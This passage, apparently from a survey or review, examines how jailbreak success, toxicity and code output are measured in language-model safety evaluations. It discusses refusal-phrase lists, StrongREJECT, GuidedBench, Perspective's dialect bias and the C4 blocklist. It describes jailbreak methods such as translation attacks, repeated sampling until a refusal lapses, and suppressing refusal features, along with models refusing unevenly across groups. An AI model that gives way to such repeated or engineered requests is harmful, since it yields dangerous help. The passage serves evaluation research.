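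Cai and colleagues compared string matching, trained classifiers and prompted language models, which were the main kinds of jailbreak evaluator then in use. Human annotators separately judged whether each of 250 responses broke the provider's rules, whether it gave information relevant to the request, and whether that information was true or, for a request such as a fake news story, faithful to what the user wanted. The distinction matters because a response that only breaks the rules is enough for an attacker who hopes to embarrass the company, but not for one who wants help with a crime and needs all three. Cai and colleagues also imagine a model that agrees to write malware but supplies a function that adds two numbers. A list of refusal phrases can't distinguish that reply from one that contains real malware, because neither reply contains a refusal.

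String matching produced both false negatives and false positives. For one attack, it detected only 44% of the responses that broke the rules. For another, it detected every response that gave truthful help, but only 39% of the responses it counted as successes gave such help.

Because of these misses, a non-refusal rate cannot be treated as an upper limit on harmful compliance. It would be one only if harmful responses never contained a listed phrase. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample. For one attack on Vicuna, 46 of 50 requests counted as successes under the phrase list and all 50 did under the model judge. A request counted as a success under the list if any reply to it lacked a refusal phrase. For the other four requests, every reply contained a listed phrase, yet the judge rated at least one reply to each as substantial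 help. Nobody had validated the judge in this setting, so some of those four ratings may be wrong.

### How StrongREJECT scores a response

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that an attacker wants useful information and that evaluators should therefore score usefulness. Their benchmark has 313 prohibited requests, chosen to be specific, answerable and reliably refused by the major models of the time. A language model reads each request and response, writes out its reasoning, and then gives three scores. One is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. The others rate how specific and how convincing the response is, from 1 to 5, and the evaluator rescales each to run from 0 to 1. The final score is

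score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0 whatever its other ratings are, and so does a non-refusal with the lowest ratings for both specificity and convincingness. If a non-refusal is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, and the response scores their average, 0.5.

The instructions define "refused" broadly, to include any response that contains nothing relevant to the request or gives no specific information that would help. Souly and colleagues set the score to zero in such cases because a good answer to the wrong question can look both specific and convincing. This rule handles the popcorn reply and the gibberish well, but it is less reliable for the "matinee" reply because the scale measures whether an answer is convincing, not whether it is true.

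The broad definition suits a measure of usefulness, but it makes a low score hard to interpret. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats low StrongREJECT scores as refusal and high scores as compliance. But a model that tried to help and wrote something vague would also score low, so a low score does not by itself show refusal, just as a missing refusal phrase does not show compliance. The scores can safely be read this way only where the models rarely give poor answers.

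### What human raters thought of non-refusal

To test the evaluator, Souly and colleagues asked five people to rate how much each of 1,361 responses would help a malicious user. The responses came from 17 attack methods and four models. Few of the attacks worked on three of the models, so the researchers added a fourth, Dolphin, a version of an open model with its safety behaviour trained away. They took the median of the five ratings as the correct answer and put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

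| Evaluator | Average error | Average size of error | Rank correlation with humans across attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked whether the response was a refusal | +0.354 | 0.407 | −0.291 |
| HarmBench, a classifier trained to detect harmful behaviour | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The phrase list rated responses 0.484 too high on average, almost half the scale, and the average size of its error was 0.580. The average size of the error is the overstatement plus the understatement, and the average error is the overstatement minus the understatement, so the overstatement is (0.580 + 0.484) / 2 = 0.532 and the understatement is 0.048. Missed harm, the understatement, made up about 8% of the total error. That share is specific to this mix of models and attacks, and the results of Cai and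 colleagues suggest that it can be much higher elsewhere.

The language model in the second row can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words, so it avoids the main weakness of a phrase list, but it still overstated harm by 0.354. Better refusal detection removes only part of the error because much of it comes from treating a non-refusal as a success.

The rank correlations compare how humans and each evaluator ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 17 attacks, the list's correlation of −0.394 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the list ranks attacks backwards. But it also isn't evidence that the list ranks them correctly, and many papers use it to rank attacks.

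This comparison favored StrongREJECT, since the same team wrote its rubric and the raters' instructions. HarmBench did nearly as well without that advantage. The comparison also put the phrase list at a disadvantage, because the raters were not judging refusal alone. It shows that the list is a poor measure of usefulness to an attacker, but does not show how well the list detects refusals.

### Attacks that make the answers worse

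Souly and colleagues suggest that the overstatement occurs because attacks that stop a model from refusing also tend to make it less competent. This effect is hard to see in ordinary models because a low score could reflect either unwillingness or inability. They ran two experiments to separate these causes.

In one experiment, researchers gave Dolphin prohibited requests modified by 37 attacks. Dolphin answers such requests even without an attack, so any difference in its scores between attacks should reflect answer quality. In a second experiment, they applied the same modifications to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse them. In both experiments, the attacks with the highest non-refusal rates on three safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers.

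Part of this pattern may come from the measurement. Souly and colleagues measured non-refusal rates with string matching, which counts a garbled reply as a non-refusal. An attack that merely confuses models would therefore appear to make them both more willing and less competent. This weakens the claim that willingness and competence trade off, but it strengthens the case against counting non-refusals. The finding is also only a tendency, since some attacks were effective by the StrongREJECT score. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less quality under the same modifications.

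An answer with no useful information can be mistaken for a dangerous one. One paper claimed a 43% success rate for an attack on GPT-4 and printed a reply that broke off just as instructions seemed to begin. Souly and colleagues later generated three complete replies to the same request. All three told the user to plan, gather materials, assemble them and test the result, but gave no information that would help someone do it.

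### Incoherent and invented successes

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, call such outputs hallucinations and describe four kinds. A reply may contradict the request's purpose, as when a model asked for hateful text writes an appeal against hatred. It may also start on topic and then drift off it, give false information, or make no sense. In one of their examples, string matching counted a reply to a technical question as a success, although the precise figure it gave contradicted an expert's reference answer. Mei and colleagues add later checks to the usual evaluation, such as running generated code in an isolated environment and comparing technical claims with expert answers. These checks are expensive, but it is hard to see how else an evaluator could establish step 4 for a technical request.

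A false answer to a harmful request still deserves attention because the model answered instead of refusing, and a more capable successor that does the same might get the answer right. Gibberish is much less concerning.

The appendix to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) contains an extreme case. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features that researchers can adjust separately, and the researchers suppressed features connected with refusal. When they deliberately made the intervention too strong in one model, it answered a dangerous chemistry request by repeating the word "the" and a request about an illegal business with ordinary advice on starting a small company. String matching counted both responses as successes, while the HarmBench classifier rejected them. These are selected examples from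 a setting known to be unstable, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. But they show that an evaluator who relied on string matching could keep strengthening the intervention and see the success rate rise even after the model had stopped writing sentences.

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The benchmark has 200 harmful questions, each with its own list of things a useful answer would have to mention or explain. A language model checks whether each item is present, and the score is the share of items found. For the cinema question, the items might be a way in and a way to avoid the usher, so a reply with only the first would score 0.5.

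They then asked a language model to find replies to eight attacks that were likely to mislead evaluators. It found 2,478, and this table gives the average score that three methods assigned to them:

| Kind of reply | Number | Phrase list | StrongREJECT | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request without adding anything | 289 | 88% | 17% | 5% |
| Misunderstands the question | 1,621 | 76% | 36% | 8% |
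| Garbled text | 468 | 74% | 11% | 4% |
| General advice | 90 | 58% | 30% | 9% |
| Agrees, then refuses | 10 | 10% | 8% | 3% |

Most of these replies were useless to an attacker, though a few contained some harmful information. The phrase list counted about 1,880 of them, or 76%, as successes. A better refusal list might have counted more, because this one includes common strings such as "is not" and "never" and will have marked some useless replies as refusals just for containing them.

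The 76% comes only from replies that the labelling model had flagged as problematic, some of which it may have mislabelled, so it isn't an overall error rate. The guidelines also don't require answers to be true. A made-up way into the cinema would get the same credit as a real one, so step 4 remains unchecked.

Huang and colleagues also point out that attacks with claimed attack success rates (ASRs) above 90% score at most about 30% on their benchmark. This contrast somewhat overstates the problem, because the benchmark score is the average share of required items in a response, measured on a new set of questions, while an ASR is the share of attempts that succeed. An attack that always produced a third of the required items would score 33% on the benchmark, but its ASR could be 0% or 100% depending on the evaluator's threshold for success.

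The problem persists in recent work. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models, using the same 50 requests for each. One family of attacks, which involves translation, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to a phrase list but in only 4 (2.7%) according to a model judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. It ranked first of the eight by the phrase list and last by the judge. Reading the 50 replies selected from Vicuna explained much of the gap, since 31 of them only translated the request back into English. For instance, a model asked for a letter of false accusations returned a sentence describing such a letter. The judge's figure needs the same caution as its other results, but the count of 31 came from reading the replies and doesn't depend on the judge.

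### More attempts, more accidental successes

Many studies run an attack several times on each request and count it as a success if any reply lacks a listed refusal phrase. Repeating the attack makes a false success more likely, even when errors are rare. If 5% of a model's replies lack a listed phrase for some harmless reason, and the replies are independent, a single attempt gives a false success 5% of the time, and 100 attempts give at least one 99.4% of the time.

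Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests with no attack. The phrase list found no successes with one reply per request, but at least one success for every request with 100 replies per request. Some of those replies were incoherent strings of words related to the topic. The model judge counted 50% of the requests as successes, and the researchers counted about 42% in an informal reading. The phrase list therefore roughly doubled the success rate, but if the lower figures are even approximately right, a model that refuses a harmful request once may well answer it when someone keeps asking.

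### When counting non-refusals is good enough

There are reasonable arguments for phrase lists, though cost is now a weak one. In 2024, Souly and colleagues could score a dozen attacks on all 313 requests for less than a dollar. Reproducibility is a better argument, because a phrase list doesn't change without notice or refuse to score a response. A company can change a hosted model without notice, and a model judge may refuse to evaluate some responses. In *GuidedBench*, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 2.4% of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini refused 5.5%.

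Researchers also often use refusal keywords to make their results comparable with earlier work. Huang and colleagues surveyed 35 attack methods and found that most of the papers behind them still used refusal keywords, they suspect because earlier papers had. But even with the same data set and scoring system, two papers reported success rates of 57.0% and 45.4% for the same attack on the same model.

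The strongest defence of string matching is that some evaluations aim to measure refusal itself. Yeo and colleagues hold that string matching can do this effectively, and object only to counting the absence of a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Souly and colleagues themselves used string matching to detect refusals when they selected requests for their benchmark. They searched nine models' responses for a strict list of rejection phrases, then sorted the unflagged responses by hand.

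This defence holds when a study's claim stops at step 2. An evaluator measuring how often a model turns away harmless medical questions can use a phrase list if people have checked it by reading that model's responses. If the study compares conditions, someone should also read a sample of unflagged responses from each one, because an intervention that garbles the output will look like one that reduces refusals. Each condition also needs the same number of attempts per request.

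An evaluator measuring harm can't use a list of refusal phrases even as a first filter without also checking the responses that contain a listed phrase, because some of them give a warning and then provide the requested help. An evaluator who has only the list's output can accurately report only the share of responses without a listed refusal phrase.

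## What toxicity word lists and scorers detect

A toxicity detector measures harm indirectly, even though it searches for harmful language itself and not, like a refusal list, for signs that a model withheld something. Its score is an inference from the words in a text to the text's effect on readers, and many words that often appear in abuse also appear in ordinary speech.

### What counts as toxic

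Most evaluations take their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found problems with both parts of this definition. The labelling instructions required only one of the two parts, so annotators could mark a rude comment as toxic even if it would drive nobody away. Toxic posts also often keep people reading. In one experiment they cite, removing such posts from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there.

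Toxicity in this sense is an effect a comment has on people in a conversation. The table lists five things that often accompany it, each with a harmless example. The dialect example comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), and the others are invented.

| Feature | Harmless text that has it |
|---|---|
| Profanity | "This damn printer has jammed again." |
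| Mention of a social group | "My aunt is a lesbian and teaches chemistry." |
| Dialect | "I saw his ass yesterday." (meaning "I saw him yesterday") |
| Negative topic | "The famine killed a third of the village." |
| Quotation of abuse | "He called me an idiot, so I reported him." |

"Nobody would notice if you stopped coming" has none of these features but could well make someone leave. Hate speech is also different, because it attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion. An insult about someone's parking is toxic but isn't hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning the difference.

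### How a text becomes a score

The simplest word-list detectors flag any text that contains a listed term. Others divide the number of matches by the length of the text. Either way, anyone can read the list to see which terms count as matches.

A trained scorer learns from comments that people have labelled which features of a text are associated with the "toxic" label, then gives each new text a score between 0 and 1. Evaluators usually call anything above 0.5 toxic. Perspective, one such scorer, scores each text without information about the speaker, the person addressed or the earlier conversation. Hartmann and colleagues report that it processes only the first 501 characters.

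The number is easy to misread. As Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out, a text that scores 0.7 isn't more severely toxic than one that scores 0.5. The scorer is only more certain about it. Even as a probability, the number needs correcting, because Jigsaw normalises its scores against a set in which half the texts are toxic. Suppose that 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 in that set are toxic. In a collection where only 9.6% of all texts are toxic, the chance for a text with the same score is

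(0.7 × 0.096) / (0.7 × 0.096 + 0.3 × 0.904) ≈ 0.20

The figure of 9.6% is the share of toxic comments in a test set used by Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Their training data also shows how a scorer can pick up the same surface cues as a list. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic too, then

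P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A scorer that treated "gay" as a toxic word would have been right more than half the time in training. For "homosexual" it would have been right about 38% of the time, and for "black" 11%. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so a scorer can learn something like a word list that nobody wrote or can inspect.

### Identity terms

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw noticed that their early toxicity scorers, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". To test for this problem, they put many identity terms into fixed templates, some harmless ("I am a ... person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ..."). This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

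They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The scorer's AUC on ordinary comments was 0.960, which did not reveal its bias. Testing each group separately can also miss the bias. In their hypothetical example, a scorer gives inflated scores to every comment that contains the word "short". Among comments with that word, toxic ones still usually score higher than harmless ones, and the AUC is 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". When all three groups are tested together, the AUC drops to 0.79, because some harmless comments about short people score higher than toxic comments about everyone else.

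They added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages, chosen to balance the terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. The AUC on the templates rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, so the balance of the data mattered, not just the amount. The gain was modest, though, and the templates are much simpler than real comments. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) later built a test set of real comments that crowdworkers had labelled for references to identity.

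Jigsaw also held a public competition on the problem, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. But they cite later studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. In another study, it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. These three findings date from 2021, so they may not describe the current version.

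### African American English

Sap and colleagues looked for a bias that can occur without any identity term. They used two collections of crowdworker-labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that researchers often used to train detectors. For each tweet, they estimated the probability that it was in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans. That probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

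Scorers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The first scorer wrongly called 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English. The second wrongly called 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of non-abusive White-aligned tweets. Yet judged by overall accuracy alone, the first scorer would have seemed to work better on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned ones (87.5%). This is probably because most AAE tweets in that collection were labeled "offensive", so a scorer that nearly always answered "offensive" would do well on them.

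One weakness is that the dialect estimate is itself a word-based detector. Some words that mark a tweet as AAE, such as "ass", also tend to offend annotators, so part of the correlation comes from this overlap. Sap and colleagues avoided the problem by also testing the first scorer on a separate collection of tweets from users who had stated their race. It labeled tweets by African American users "offensive" about 1.5 times as often as tweets by White users. With the dialect estimate, the ratio was more than 2. The smaller ratio is probably the better measure of bias, though this still assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average.

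Perspective had a similar problem. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of African American English understand the first as harmless.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether the human labels were at fault. They had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each version of the task. Without background information, workers judged that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. This fell to 33.1% when they saw a note about the dialect and to 30.1% when they were told to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if ignorance of the dialect explains even part of the drop, the training labels partly measured the annotators' unfamiliarity with AAE, and a scorer that matched those labels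 perfectly would still mismeasure toxicity.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, has a documented bias toward over-flagging African American English. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so outsiders can measure this bias but can't trace it to the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw.

### The blocklist behind C4

C4 is a large collection of English web pages that Google researchers built in 2019 to train language models. They deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was first written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex".

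Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the word-list filter. This version had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million and 156 billion in C4, so the list had removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Longer texts are more likely to trigger a match, as with refusal lists that search a whole response.

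Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Not all of the remaining 69% of pages were removed by mistake, because the makers also wanted to exclude hateful and obscene text. The researchers also read a small sample of removed pages and found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

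The differences between dialects were much larger. The list removed 42% of pages in AAE and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues identified dialect with the same word-based model as Sap and colleagues, which was trained on tweets rather than web pages. A single slang word could both put a page in the AAE category and get it removed, so part of the gap may come from the way pages were classified.

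They advised against word blocklists for web data, and some later collections have checked the web address instead of the text. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes filtering adult content with a blocklist of about 3.7 million sites and pages, taken from a set of lists that schools commonly use. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which covers the training data for a family of open models, reports excluding 4.6 million domains and also scoring each address by the listed words in it. Neither rule would delete a hospital's page for using the word "sex" in its text. But blocking a whole site also removes its harmless pages, and the address score still depends on a word list.

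### Models tuned to score well

By 2021, researchers were using labelled comments and toxicity scorers to make language models less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four such methods on OpenAI's GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Steering the model away from text that a toxicity classifier would flag multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, perplexity on African American English rose from about three times that on White-aligned English to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. Xu and colleagues had already used Perspective to screen out toxic tweets, so the models got worse even on text that a toxicity scorer accepted.

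Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgement. They trained a model on C4 after deleting pages that scored above a threshold, and combined this filtering with other methods. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages. Without these methods, there was a 44% chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt would score above 0.5. The strongest combination cut this to 1%. Human raters also judged the text less toxic, and their average ratings of the different methods largely rose and fell with Perspective's.

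Human ratings no longer matched the toxicity scores at the top of the scale. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the outputs that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Among outputs that scored above 0.5 from the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

A toxicity detector's precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer. With a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.02, precision is 91% if 20% of outputs are toxic but only 29% if 1% are. As a developer removes toxic text, false positives therefore account for more of the remaining score, and a further drop in the score may just mean that the model mentions gay people less often.

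The scorer and human raters also disagreed about dialect. For the model with the strictest training filter, the chance that at least one of 25 outputs scored high was 0.22 with African American English (AAE) prompts and 0.14 with White-aligned ones. Average human toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, so people didn't rate the AAE outputs as more toxic. These ratings cast doubt on the scorer's gap but don't disprove it, because they cover only 100 outputs per group, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, and an average isn't the same measure as the worst of 25 attempts.

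Some of the scorer's errors came from truncated text and had nothing to do with people. The usual test cut each output off after 20 tokens, which sometimes split the last word. The scorer could then rate a harmless sentence as toxic because its last word, "assembly", had been cut to "ass".

### A scorer that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, often without telling users, so the same text could get a different score from one year to the next. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 sentence openings taken from the web. In the original 2020 scores, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic. When the same prompts were rescored in February 2023, only 11,676 did, a fall of 46% (the paper says 49%). Only 232 prompts changed from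 non-toxic to toxic.

Changes to Perspective can affect rankings because benchmarks often store old scores. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, listed 37 models, and Perspective had scored each one's outputs around the time the model joined. When HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs together. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd on the same outputs when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, a small change that moved it so far because many models had similar shares. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

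A new detoxification method could therefore seem better than an older one only because its outputs were scored with a later version of the scorer. Rescoring can't show which version was more valid. Jigsaw retrained the service partly to correct biases, so some of the decline in scores may reflect fewer false positives. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore all outputs together before comparing them. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model.

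Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to follow that advice with it after then. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a record, and they found no available replacement with both a fixed version and a clearly stated construct.

The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) used a Detoxify model to score hateful texts that language models had refused to rewrite politely. For almost every language model, the refused texts scored above their dataset's average, and the study concludes that the models tend to refuse inputs with higher "semantic toxicity". That may be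 right, but the language models and the scorer could also be reacting to the same slurs, group names or dialect words, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A hate lexicon and the word "can't"

HurtLex, a lexicon of hateful words, flagged every refusal because "can" was an entry, which shows how one bad entry can create a difference between groups. Kashif and colleagues asked three models what action to take, and also how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person described. Each of the two datasets had 60 prompts, which varied the person's nationality and mental health history. Each model answered two phrasings of every prompt, giving 360 responses per dataset.

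All 154 refusals came from Llama 3.1. In the dataset about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15 (95% interval 1.52 to 3.31). In the dataset about actions, the ratio was 1.76, though curly apostrophes had at first reduced it to 1.15.

Bias audits often drop refusals before scoring. Kashif and colleagues scored the responses with and without refusals, using seven instruments. The table gives HurtLex's average score for North Korean prompts divided by its average for American ones, so a value above 1 would suggest more hurtful language about North Koreans.

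| Dataset | Without refusals | With refusals | With refusals, "can" removed from the lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Actions | 0.92 | 1.50 | 0.97 |

Refusals had such a large effect because HurtLex scores depend on response length. "I can't assist with that request" becomes seven tokens once the software splits "can't", and one match ("can") in seven tokens is a high rate. A long answer with several matches can easily score lower. Llama refused North Koreans more often, so their average score rose. Deleting "can" from the word list reversed the apparent disparity in the first dataset and nearly eliminated it in the second. Deleting one entry and rescoring is an easy test that would work for most word lists.

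Even without the entry "can", HurtLex flagged between 85% and 90% of the ordinary answers, on entries such as "disorder" and "political", which are natural words in answers about mental health and North Korea. The ratio of 0.79 is therefore no better a measure of hate than the ratio of 1.18.

Toxic-bert, a scorer from the Detoxify family, flagged none of the 154 refusals, and a second lexicon flagged four. These results were correct as measures of offensive wording, since a polite refusal isn't offensive, but misleading as measures of bias. Including the refusals lowered the second lexicon's ratio from 2.16 to 1.95 in one dataset and from 0.98 to 0.81 in the other, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to be treated better. Kashif and colleagues argue that no score of a single response can reveal unequal refusal, because the inequality exists only between sets of responses.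 They recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the content scores.

All the refusals in the study came from one model, the three models were small, and North Korean prompts may trigger refusals because of sanctions rather than prejudice. One person checked the refusals, and nobody read a random sample of the unflagged responses to estimate how many the filter had missed. The filter's four known false positives were all on North Korean prompts, and the researchers removed them, which lowered the first ratio slightly, from 2.25 to 2.15. These limits don't affect the finding about "can", which anyone can verify by deleting the entry.

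### Is a rough score good enough for screening?

Despite these findings, a score that ignores context could still be useful for screening. Nobody can read a million outputs, and reading toxic text for hours harms people. The score only has to pick out the outputs most likely to be toxic so that a person can read them carefully. Perspective seems accurate enough for that. Welbl and colleagues' raters were more likely to call a text toxic when its Perspective score was higher, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective outperformed academic hate speech models in realistic tests, though it did poorly in absolute terms.

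A toxicity scorer can greatly reduce the number of outputs that people have to read. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are toxic, and that a scorer has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05. It flags 80 toxic outputs and 495 non-toxic ones. People then read 575 outputs instead of 10,000 and find four fifths of the toxic ones.

The 20 missed outputs are harder to deal with because they won't be a random fifth of the toxic ones. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, which depends on background knowledge. Readers who see only flagged texts won't see these misses, and a small check of the unflagged texts may not help, since a random sample of 200 from the 9,425 would contain fewer than 0.5 toxic texts on average.

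False positives do less harm if a person reviews them, but they still affect some groups more than others. At the rates Sap and colleagues found in the smaller collection, reviewers would receive 463 of every 1,000 harmless AAE tweets and 90 of every 1,000 harmless White-aligned ones. Dixon and colleagues noted that the consequences depend on how a website uses the scores. A website that deletes high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss gay life. One that reviews high-scoring comments first may publish them sooner than others, and one that publishes everything in a batch may treat all authors alike. Review also helps only if the reviewer has information the scorer lacked. The crowdworkers who saw AAE tweets without any background made some of the same mistakes.

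Researchers often use toxicity scorers for purposes other than screening. Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Researchers usually publish the score as the result of an evaluation, and filtering removes text before anyone reads it, so the defence of scorers as screening tools covers neither use. Human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues suggest that an unreviewed score can still separate models whose toxicity differs greatly. The score is much weaker evidence when the models write about different groups, respond to different dialects or were scored with different versions of the tool.

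## What code detectors detect

Evaluators use the label "code" for at least five attributes of an answer. The answer can contain code, meaning text a computer could run. It can have text in a code block, the box that chat programs use to set code apart. It can use a particular programming language. Its code can do what the user asked for. And its code can be insecure, meaning an attacker could exploit it. These different uses of the label complicate detection, which ought to be easier for code than for refusal or toxicity because programming languages have fixed grammars and people rarely write in one by accident.

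Suppose a user asks for a Python function that looks up a customer in a database by name. The simplest way is to paste the name into the database command. This works, but someone could enter a "name" that contains commands, and the database would run them. Passing the name separately from the command prevents this. The table classifies five invented replies.

| Reply | Contains code | Code block | Python | Fulfils the request | Insecure |
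|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python that pastes the name in, typed as plain text | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Python that passes the name separately, in a code block | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rust (another language) that pastes the name in, in a code block | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A Python function that does nothing, in a code block | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A list of customers, in a code block | No | Yes | No | No | No |

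No two columns are the same, so a detector that gets one of these attributes right for every reply gets each of the others wrong for at least one reply.

### What common patterns follow

In Python, "def" begins a function and "print(" displays a result. A detector that searches for these strings finds most Python programs longer than a few lines. It misses most Rust programs, because Rust uses "fn" and "println!(" instead. If the designer forgets to require a space after "def", the detector also flags any answer that contains "definitely".

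Words such as "class" and "return" are keywords in many languages, so a detector that searches for them is less biased toward Python. But they also appear in ordinary English sentences, such as "Return the form before class". Semicolons at the ends of lines are common in C, Java and Rust but rare in Python, so a detector that relied on them would miss most Python code, the opposite bias from one that searched for "def".

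Three backticks mark a code block in Markdown, the notation most chatbots use for formatting. *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models* (2025) uses a regex to find these marks and decide whether a model returned a program, then searches the program for harmful words. This is fast and usually works with chatbots. But if a system prompt asks for plain text, the model can return the same code without backticks, and the regex will miss it. Some models also put recipes or letters in code blocks, which the regex would count as programs.

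Even regexes written to analyse code are more accurate for some languages than for others. *On-the-Fly Syntax Highlighting using Neural Networks* (2022) tested several ways of colouring the parts of a program in an editor. On the simplest of its four tasks, the regex method had a median accuracy of 0.94 for Python, 0.87 for Java and 0.80 for Kotlin.

### When a change of language looks like less code

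There seems to be no published safety evaluation in which a code detector turned out to measure which programming language the model used rather than whether it wrote code, so the following example is hypothetical. An evaluator gives a model 100 questions under each of two system prompts, A and B, and counts the answers that contain "def", "import" or "print(". Under each prompt, 60 answers contain code, but prompt B leads the model to write much of it in Rust.

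| Condition | Answers with code | Python answers flagged | Rust answers flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 57 of 60 | none written | 57% |
| B | 60 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 23% |

The measured rate falls by more than half, although the model writes code as often as before. The detector finds 95% of Python programs in both conditions but only 10% of Rust programs, perhaps those that include a Python version for comparison. As with refusals in different wordings, the overall true positive rate depends on the mix, here the mix of languages, and it is 0.95 for A and 0.38 for B. An evaluator who had validated the detector on Python answers would have found nothing wrong. Testing the detector on the same short program in several languages would have exposed the problem before any model ran.

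The drop from 57% to 23% would look like an improvement in safety if the evaluation measured how often a model writes attack tools, but like a loss of usefulness if it measured willingness to help programmers.

### Code answers in emergent-misalignment experiments

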